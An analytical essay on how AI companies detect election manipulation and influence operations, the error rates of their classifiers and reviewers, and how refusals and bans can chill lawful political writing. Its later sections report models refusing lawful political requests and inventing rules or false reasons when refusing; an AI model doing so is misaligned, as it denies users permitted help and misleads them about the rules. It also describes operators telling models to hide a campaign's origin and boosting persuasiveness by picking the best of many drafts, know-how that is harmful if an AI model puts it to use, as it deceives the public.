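OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers for the other three but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

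In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Like the EU's ban, it requires both an effect on people and a certain level of harm, but Google DeepMind can apply it by testing a model on many volunteers, without proving how it affected any one of them.

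Such a test may still underestimate how persuasive customers can make the model. A customer can change the instructions, or generate a dozen replies and send the one a second model predicts will be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used the second method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, and raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

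## How do companies detect violations, and how often are they wrong?

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said it would rely partly on its campaigning ban and on investigations of misuse. Both depend on finding violations, which are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 20 violations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand permitted conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms in the same million.

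### Four layers of detection

The first layer of detection is the model itself, which developers train to refuse some requests. A refusal comes before any of the text is written, but the company doesn't learn from it who is asking, and the user may write the text without the model.

The second layer is a classifier that runs during the conversation and can block a request or a reply. It has to work fast because people are waiting. A company can also respond to a suspicious request with something milder than a block. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that requests for images of election interference now produce cartoons instead of realistic pictures. A satirist loses much less by getting a cartoon than by getting nothing, so OpenAI can justify doing this on weaker evidence.

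In the third layer, the company reviews an account's activity over time. Using the same template in session after session may be stronger evidence of a violation than a single request for fifty posts. After an investigation, Anthropic often builds automated detections for the pattern of behaviour it found, to recognise the same operators if they return.

Human investigators are the last layer of detection. They can compare what an account wrote with what later appeared on websites and social media, but there are far too few of them to check everyone. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so investigators could have looked closely at only a tiny fraction of them.

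### Labelled examples or a written policy

The older way to build a classifier is to collect thousands of messages, have people label each one as violating or not, and train a small model to reproduce the labels. The policy's wording affects the classifier only through how the labellers apply it.

Training a classifier on labelled examples works poorly for rules that change. A classifier trained on Anthropic's 2024 rules would have learned to flag honest campaign speeches, and its examples would have needed relabelling when the company allowed those speeches in 2025. Real violations are also hard to collect. At a rate of 0.002% of conversations, a company would have to search half a billion conversations to find 10,000 violations. It can write artificial examples or reuse material from past investigations, but then the classifier learns to recognise operations like those the company has already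 imagined or caught.

A newer method is to give a model the written policy along with each message and ask whether the message complies. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A company that uses them can change a rule and deploy it in hours, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this method when a subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce, and good explanations matter more than speed. Rules on persuasion meet at least the first two conditions.

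The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model's label matched the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Share of messages with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally | 52.2% |
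| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores understate the model's accuracy on individual policies. If the test used ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 92.6% of the time would get all ten right for 46.3% of messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used, so outsiders can't convert the scores into an error rate for a single policy.

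OpenAI also tested the models on two public collections of messages and reported *F1 scores*. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of real violations that the classifier catches, and is high only when both are high. The larger model scored 82.9% on one collection and 79.3% on the other. Neither collection was designed to test rules on campaigning or influence operations.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning also uses a lot of computing power. Maginative reports that it has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the slower reasoning model checks, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

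OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including standards that differ from the policy it was asked to apply. If a company passed this reasoning on to a suspended user, the user might appeal against a rule that doesn't exist.

### Twenty in a million

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of permitted conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

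precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million conversations with 20 violations, it catches 19 and wrongly flags about 10,000. About 0.19% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer would have to open about 527 flagged conversations to find each violation. A more sensitive classifier would hardly help, because it could catch only one more violation. For 90% of flags to be correct, the company would have to cut false flags to about two in a million conversations.

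The published scores are far from that. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 messages, 300 of which are violations. A classifier that catches 249 of them and wrongly flags 51 permitted messages has an F1 score of 83%, about the same as OpenAI's model. Its false positive rate is 51 out of 700, or 7.3%. At those rates, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 73,000 false flags and 17 correct ones.

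The estimate of 20 violations is uncertain. If the 0.002% refers to the whole sample, it represents five conversations, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 47 violations per million. If it refers only to the American conversations in the sample, the count is smaller and the uncertainty greater. The base rate may also change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the October analysis. Anthropic says misuse remained rare, but even if violations had also risen tenfold, the classifier in the example would have had a precision below 2%.

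The base rate also depends on a model's judgement. The October figures came from Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude reads sampled conversations and answers fixed questions about them. If nobody removed mistaken labels afterwards, the tool wrongly flagged at most about five conversations in 250,000, which is a very low false positive rate. However, a tool can achieve that by flagging almost nothing, and the 0.002% figure does not measure how many violations the tool missed.

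A company can raise the base rate of violations by forbidding more. In 2024, when Anthropic still banned campaigning, most of the election violations it found were for campaigning, according to its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves honest campaign material. Under a broad ban, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 violations, and the classifier from the example would catch 950 of them. Its precision would rise from 0.19% to about 9%, with almost the same number of mistakes, because the honest campaigners it flagged would now count as correct catches. Precision figures from OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not be comparable, because OpenAI still bans scaled campaign messages and Anthropic does not.

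### Who gets the false flags

A 1% error rate is unlikely to fall evenly on all conversations, since a request for a spreadsheet formula looks nothing like a fake voter letter. A company can filter out such requests by topic before it looks for violations. Anthropic found that 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. The table applies those shares to a million conversations, on the assumption that the filter removes none of the 20 violations.

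| Conversations the classifier checks | Permitted conversations checked | False flags at 1% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 999,980 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Political | 57,480 | about 575 | 3% |
| About elections or voting | 5,080 | about 51 | 27% |

The filter removes most of the mistakes, but the remaining ones all affect people who were discussing politics. Most of those people are doing something mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million publicly available conversations with AI models and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users asked for information, drafted text and worked through documents far more often than they stated opinions. The paper counted complaints to public agencies as political, which would include a tenant's letter to a housing office. A classifier that looks for persuasive letters to officials could easily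 flag that letter.

The filter may also miss some real violations. For example, Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns covers fake hotel reviews, which a check limited to conversations about elections would not find.

### A second look

A company can also pass flagged conversations to a more careful reviewer. This table starts with the same million conversations, without a topic filter, and uses invented error rates for the second and third checks.

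| After this stage | Violations remaining | Permitted conversations remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, which catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Slower model, which keeps 90% of real violations and 1% of false flags | 17 | 100 | 15% |
| Human reviewer, who keeps 95% of real violations and 2% of false flags | 16 | 2 | 89% |

The human reviewer reads about 117 conversations, instead of the 10,000 they would have to read if they checked the fast classifier's output directly. But the process misses four of the 20 violations, because each stage discards a few real ones.

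The table's estimates are too optimistic because they assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. For example, the fast classifier might flag the residents' request for forty letters against the dam because one person asked for letters in forty voices, and the slower model would flag it for the same reason. If the slower model kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would reach the human reviewer, and precision at that point would be less than 1%. The reviewer would also be reading the same request, so clearing the residents would require a fact from somewhere else, such as who signed the letters.

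Reviewing whole accounts adds some information of that kind. Suppose a company investigates only accounts with ten or more flags. If each of an honest user's 100 conversations has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the user has less than a one in ten million chance of being investigated. An operator with 50 violations among 100 conversations would get about 48 flags.

But false flags on one account often have the same cause. A campaign's press officer writes similar things every day, and the classifier may wrongly flag one in five conversations for the same reason. After 100 conversations, the press officer would have about 20 false flags, which a reviewer might mistake for a pattern of abuse. Account review therefore removes random mistakes well, but it can make systematic ones look more convincing.

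### Anthropic's 600 prompts

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic sent each model 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Opus responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 99.8% of the time, or one mistake in 600 requests.

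This is a good result, and including legitimate requests makes the test much more useful, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But 300 prompts can't rule out a small error rate. If a model wrongly refuses a share p of legitimate requests, the chance that it makes no mistakes in 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a perfect score does not rule out a true error rate of almost 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. About 5,000 in every million conversations are permitted election conversations. A model with that error rate would wrongly refuse about 50 of them, more than twice the number of actual violations.

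The test also measures how the model answers, the first of the four layers. It doesn't show how often Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation or how often its reviewers suspend the wrong account. Even if it did test a classifier, the equal split between harmful and legitimate requests would make the classifier's flags look more accurate than they would be in real use. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests would flag 285 of the harmful prompts and three of the legitimate ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. If violations were as rare as in Anthropic's October estimate, only 0.19% of its flags would be correct.

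To show that a classifier wrongly flags no more than two in a million, a company would have to run it on about 1.5 million permitted conversations without a false flag. Recall is even harder to measure at these rates, because the classifier in the example misses only one violation per million conversations. A reviewer would have to search nearly a million unflagged conversations to find one miss.

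Anthropic also simulated influence operations in longer conversations that followed real operators' tactics step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The lower scores make sense because each step of an operation can look harmless. In a third test, Anthropic checked whether models could plan and run a campaign without a human prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

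### A think tank with borrowed experts

Companies have found influence operations largely by comparing users' conversations with outside evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one such investigation, from August 2026. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian but mostly asked for comments in English, and they told ChatGPT to hide any sign that a Russian speaker was behind the comments. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Israel.

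Each of these requests was fairly ordinary on its own, because a press officer at a real think tank might ask for posts about its articles every day. OpenAI's investigators matched the generated posts to accounts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, then examined the institute's website. They sampled 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online. It credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

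Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans used "traffic-light coalition" for an alliance of parties whose colours are red, yellow and green. Someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

OpenAI's models had not produced the website's articles, so a classifier run on ChatGPT conversations would have covered only the promotional posts. The Russian prompts and the instruction to hide their origin were good reasons for suspicion, but the copied articles and misused names showed that the expertise the posts promoted was largely fabricated.

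The campaign's posts typically got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts and communities. Category Three means that the campaign appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

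### The status reports

Refusing a request may do little to stop a campaign. In an earlier case, from mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

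OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) explains that the user's report exposed the operation by naming a hashtag the operators had launched, which called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, attached to memes that matched the report's themes. Another of the user's reports described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. That report used an unusual name for the site, which matched the logo of a site OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

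A classifier trained to find propaganda might well have missed the most important request, because a status report is addressed to a supervisor and doesn't try to persuade the public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another China-linked campaign whose operators also had ChatGPT edit their work reports.

The campaign against Takaichi had almost no audience. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's report, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user also described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public evidence, but the user was reporting on the programme's work and may have had reason to exaggerate its success.

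A message's text gives little indication of how many people will see it. In another case in the same report, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

### Nine operations on Claude

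Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations. Anthropic found seven of them through its own detection and investigation. Its investigations of the other two began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner and one from OpenAI.

The largest network by number of articles belonged to a French digital advertising agency. It ran about 70 invented news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 fake commenters, and it published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency used Claude to write stories and to rewrite real journalism with different political slants. Many legitimate publishers also ask for articles to be rewritten, so one such request is unremarkable. But on 11 September 2025, several of the supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles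 about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators then found that all the sites ran on shared infrastructure, which tied them to a single Claude account. The articles drew little observable response, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

The Kenyan case is the closest to the dam letters. One user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people rather than a coordinated campaign. The residents' secretary would also ask for many texts in many voices, but would have no reason to add that instruction. The instruction showed the deceptive purpose that Anthropic's rule on fake personas requires, so nobody had to infer it. Even so, Anthropic began investigating only after a tip from OpenAI about related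 activity on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had reached any real people and put the operation in Category One.

Anthropic rated three of the other cases Category Three and two Category Two. It gave the highest rating, Category Four, to a Russian-run operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. It did not rate the remaining case, in which four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, including captions and headlines for live television. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media outlets. Some of those outlets, such as RT, broadcast under their own names, so part of their output is closer to propaganda than to an influence operation. A rule against concealment may therefore work best against operations that reach few people.

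Neither company publishes an error rate for its investigators. The cases are detailed, and both companies usually distinguish what they know from what they suspect, but outsiders can check only the public evidence, because the prompts remain private. The published cases are also a selected group, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers can't tell from them how often investigators cleared someone after a closer look, or how often nobody investigated at all.

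A company can use outside tips to estimate what share of violations it misses. Suppose researchers and other companies report 20 operations to Anthropic in a year, and it had already found 12 of them. Its estimated recall for such operations would be about 60%. The true figure would probably be lower, because careless operators are easier for everyone to find. But this method only requires the company to record each tip and whether it already knew about the operation, which is far less work than searching millions of unflagged conversations for violations its classifiers missed.

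## Do these rules deter or block lawful speech?

A wrongly flagged user may lose a draft or an account. Other people who were never flagged may hear about it and stop making similar requests. Justice Marshall described this chilling effect in *Grayned* as a harm of vague laws. Clear rules can have the same effect if the people who enforce them make mistakes.

### Why mistakes deter people

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of how rules deter lawful speech in a 1978 article. Every legal process makes errors, so even lawful speech carries some risk of punishment. Schauer objected to deterrence only when it spread to lawful speech. A ban on fake voter letters, for example, ought to deter people from faking them. He also argued that wrongly punishing speech does more harm than wrongly allowing it, so lawmakers should write rules that err towards allowing it.

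A simple formula expresses this argument. Let p be the probability that a flagged use really is a violation, H the harm of leaving a violation alone, and W the harm of penalising a permitted use. Acting on the flag does less expected harm than ignoring it when

p > W / (W + H)

If the two harms are equal, the company should act whenever a violation is more likely than not. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the company should be 90% sure before suspending. If a wrongful refusal is a tenth as bad as a missed violation, a 9% chance of a violation is enough to refuse. The formula supports different thresholds for different penalties, but someone still has to estimate W and H.

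Users make a similar calculation. Suppose the residents' secretary thinks she has a one in 500 chance of losing an account worth $5,000 to her business if she asks for forty letters about the dam. Her expected loss is $10, so she will drop the request if the letters are worth less than that to her, and she has no reason to count the loss to the newspaper's readers.

The law professor Leslie Kendrick objects that courts mostly guess how much speech a rule deters. This is a serious problem for Schauer's argument, because the more people a rule deters, the more correction it needs.

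*Speiser v. Randall* (1958) shows why the burden of proof also matters. California gave veterans a property-tax exemption only if they declared that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Lawrence Speiser and several others refused to sign. The Supreme Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people who advocated overthrow, but it rejected the procedure because it made veterans prove that they didn't. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people who carry that burden will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The veterans risked losing only a tax break, a penalty more like having an account closed than going to prison.

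### Refused requests

These rules can block lawful speech when a model refuses a request or a company suspends an account, and they can deter it when a user decides not to make a request. Outsiders can count refusals by sending test prompts to a model, but only the company can count suspensions. There is no record of the requests that users decided not to make.

Some of this loss is deliberate. OpenAI's ban on scaled messages covers lawful speech, so a campaign that obeys it gives up that speech even if OpenAI never makes an enforcement error.

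The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 lawful prompts to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. The subjects included reparations for racism in the United States and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers asked for arguments in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting a view in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it added counterarguments. The table gives the share of prompts each model accepted.

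| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | Facebook posts, same company's model in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 0% |
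| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | Not tested |

The test was small. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, and the gap between GPT-5 and Claude on Facebook posts is only four prompts. They also chose the subjects themselves, so the refusal rates don't describe ordinary use.

Claude refused fewer requests after Anthropic's written policy became stricter. In February 2024, when Anthropic's ban on political advocacy applied only to businesses, Claude refused to write any of the Facebook posts. By the second test, the ban covered every user and any political "issue or position", yet Claude wrote more than half of the posts. A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of what a usage policy does.

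More recent tests found fewer refusals. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models Swedish-language writing tasks based on 107 policy proposals from that year's election, such as an aviation tax. The tasks included essays and blog posts, with neutral, positive and negative framings. The models refused about 0.9% of the 148,302 requests, probably partly because most of the proposals are ordinary party politics.

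*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with matched requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. Refusals ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3, even though an earlier Grok had accepted everything in the 2025 test. A refusal rate can also hide unequal help. When asked to criticise two religions, one model listed ten kinds of harm by Christianity but declined "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique. A user who saw only one answer could not notice the difference.

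In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about places that allow such criticism and 34% of requests about places that punish it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive governments' laws applied.

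Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, refused 47.5% of the requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, refused 7.5%. Anthropic dropped its ban on advocacy between those two dates, so the old rule may still have influenced Opus's responses. But the models also differ in other ways, and the Oversight Board could not determine what caused any of the refusals. Sonnet still refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places.

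A chatbot stops people from speaking when it won't help them express their own opinions. Researchers sometimes count a different kind of refusal, in which the chatbot withholds its own opinion, but this doesn't stop anyone from speaking. For example, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT declined to take a side on abortion in 7% of answers, while five other systems declined in 76% to 100%.

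### Rules that models invent

A refusal may also mislead the user about the rules. When the Oversight Board tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused four of five requests for flyers against Turkey's president but wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. In one refusal, it stated that its rule covered any political figure, "regardless of country". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave a doubtful reason for refusing to repeat some Wikipedia articles on social issues. It said they were too long, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counted more than 380 cases in which it had repeated longer ones.

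*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives an example of how a refusal might discourage someone. A user asked Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, for a persuasive email encouraging atheism, and it refused because the email "could be considered propaganda". A user who believed this might not ask again, even after switching to a newer model that would write the email. That would be a chilling effect, even though there may never have been a rule against such emails.

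### Suspended accounts

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Users therefore appealed 3.6% of bans and won 3.3% of those appeals, so Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 850.

More than one ban in 850 may have been wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 47,000 bans would have been wrong in total. That estimate could be too high, because many banned accounts probably belong to spammers who wouldn't bother to appeal. It could also be too low, because honest users may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and a reviewer given the same misleading evidence the classifier used may repeat its mistake.

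The figures cover breaches of all of Anthropic's terms, including its rules on where people may use Claude. They don't show how many bans concerned elections or deceptive campaigns, how many began with a classifier, or how long appeals took, which is what a campaign would most need to know. Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the following six months, so the older appeal rates may no longer hold.

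OpenAI's threat reports describe bans one operation at a time. They give much more detail about each case, but no total or appeal rate to compare with Anthropic's, so journalists and researchers can't tell which company more often suspends people for lawful political writing.

### From "learn" to "suspect"

Anthropic's policy of September 2025 let it act "if we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Rijo compared the two versions and noted that the text in force since 12 November 2026 begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy". Read literally, this is a large change, because Anthropic no longer needs an actual violation to act, and a company can reasonably suspect someone who has broken no rule.

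The change may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic must often have acted on probabilities under the old wording too. Violations are so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false flags, and investigators seldom have proof of who will publish a text. "Suspect" may therefore describe the existing practice more accurately. The new wording also adds milder penalties (warnings and limits), although Anthropic's enforcement page had already mentioned warnings in January 2026.

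Another change more clearly helps users. The old policy said Anthropic might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", so a blocked user could conclude that Anthropic was accusing her of breaking the policy. The current text says that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". A campaign volunteer who is blocked can therefore rephrase her request with less reason to fear for her account. But the policy doesn't say whether blocks can contribute to suspicion of a violation, so she may still worry about being blocked repeatedly.

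The main weakness is that the policy sets the same trigger for sending a warning and closing an account. By Schauer's reasoning, Anthropic should need much stronger evidence to close an account than to send a warning. Its reviewers may well apply such a scale, but the policy's enforcement paragraph doesn't require them to.

The appeal then raises the problem from *Speiser*. Suppose Anthropic suspends the secretary's account because forty letters from one account look like astroturfing. She has to show before the vote on the dam that forty real residents supported the letters, perhaps by collecting their names and statements. If reviewers demanded that much proof, other associations would learn to ask for fewer letters, even if every honest secretary eventually got her account back.

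### Requests nobody made

The best-known attempt to measure a chilling effect online concerned surveillance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney (2016) examined 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views fell by 20% to 30% after the disclosures, depending on the calculation. Penney concluded that fear of surveillance had deterred people from reading lawful material.

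The timing suggests that the disclosures deterred readers, but there are other possible explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the disclosures, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high and about to fall anyway. Page views also can't show why any particular reader stayed away.

Related studies disagree about the size of the effect. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Sören Preibusch found that people's privacy habits hardly changed after the disclosures, despite heavy news coverage. Even a precise figure for Wikipedia would not apply to AI policies, because a reader who fears a security agency has more at stake than a writer who fears losing a chatbot account.

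People also hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with penalties. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 390 social media users and interviews with 20. People who had larger audiences and felt less supported were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did speak often adjusted their views towards the group's. A resident who doesn't ask for a letter against the dam may therefore be worried about her neighbours' reactions rather than Anthropic's rules.

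Some users expect AI companies to censor them. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might withhold information on abortion and contraception in some states. Their worry does not show that they are deterred, because they may still ask.

Nobody appears to have measured how much lawful speech AI usage policies deter. It is plausible that they chill political writing, and also that hardly anyone reads them. Users who have never read a policy can still learn from refusals what not to ask, but they would be responding more to the model's behaviour than to the written rule.

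Anthropic could use its own records to start estimating how many requests its campaigning ban deterred, because it lifted the ban on a known date. Suppose requests for honest campaign material rose from 10 to 16 in every 10,000 conversations on Claude after September 2025, and from 10 to 12 on a chatbot whose rules had stayed the same. The difference between the two increases, four requests per 10,000 conversations, would be a rough estimate of the requests the ban had deterred. It wouldn't separate users who had read the ban from users who had given up after refusals, and it would miss anyone who had left Claude and never heard that the rule had changed.

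### Writing the letter without the model

Someone whom a chatbot refuses to help with a letter can still write it herself or ask another model, which answers much of the concern about lawful speech. In the 2025 test, Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts, including every one that another model refused. A company's refusal removes only one tool, so it restricts speech less than a criminal conviction, which can stop a person from speaking at all.

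This reply depends on companies having different rules. Suppose a user can try five models, each of which refuses 20% of a certain kind of political request. If their refusals are independent, all five will refuse the same request about 0.03% of the time. If all five companies have copied the same rule, that will happen 20% of the time, and switching models won't help. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned campaigning during the 2024 US election, so companies' rules can converge. Governments can also cause this. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere.

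Many people don't choose the AI model they use. It may come inside a word processor or an office assistant that their employer bought, and they may not know which company built the model. The Oversight Board warns that a refusal in one underlying model can spread to every product that uses it. Its researchers tested the underlying models directly, so they showed that this could happen, but not how often it does.

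The advice to write unaided has also become less helpful as more people use AI to write. If the dam company's staff can use AI to produce a polished objection to every argument in an afternoon, a resident whose chatbot refuses to help can still speak, but she has to compete with them on her own. The refusal hurts her more if she writes slowly, has a disability that makes typing hard, or is writing in her third language. It hurts a professional campaign much less, because the campaign can hire a copywriter.

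## How would a rule on persuasion have to be drafted to be enforced?

A precise rule costs more to write than a loose one. The economics of that choice come from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. The drafters of a rule decide once what it forbids, while a standard leaves other people to work that out again for each case. A rule therefore pays when many similar cases will come up. If it takes D extra hours to draft and saves s hours in each of n cases, it is worth writing when

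n × s > D

Suppose a clear rule takes 600 hours to draft and test. A reviewer needs ten minutes to decide whether a letter exerts "undue influence", but one minute to count letters. The clear rule saves nine minutes a case, so after 4,000 cases it has saved as much time as it took to draft and test. A company that handles millions of conversations could reach that number quickly.

Language models weaken this argument but don't remove it. A model can apply a loose standard almost as easily as a rule based on a count, but Neumann and Overdorf (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a written policy in a prompt can't fully govern what the model does. Kaplow also considered the burden on the people who have to obey a rule, who are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what it requires. A faster classifier doesn't help a campaign volunteer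 work out what "scaled" means.

Some cases are too rare and too varied to justify a specific rule. Few customers run 70 invented news sites, and the next one will probably do it differently, so it makes sense for investigators to apply a general standard by hand. Requests for letters, speeches and emails arrive every day, so a company should write rules for them in advance.

### The edge of every rule

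Some cases will remain unclear however carefully a rule is drafted. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called the clear cases the *core* and the doubtful ones the *penumbra*. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why drafters can't eliminate the penumbra. They don't know every situation that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in situations they didn't foresee.

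A ban on invented names has the same problem. Suppose a women's refuge asks for help with a fundraising campaign in which former residents tell their stories under changed names. The drafters wanted to protect readers from fake witnesses and never considered real witnesses who need to hide their identities. They have to choose between protecting readers and protecting witnesses when the request arrives.

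Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the park rule would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The law was surely meant for the second man, even though only the passenger slept.

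A rule against "letters in several voices" would have the same problem. It would cover the residents' secretary, who asks for forty letters at once, but not a consultant who asks for them one at a time.

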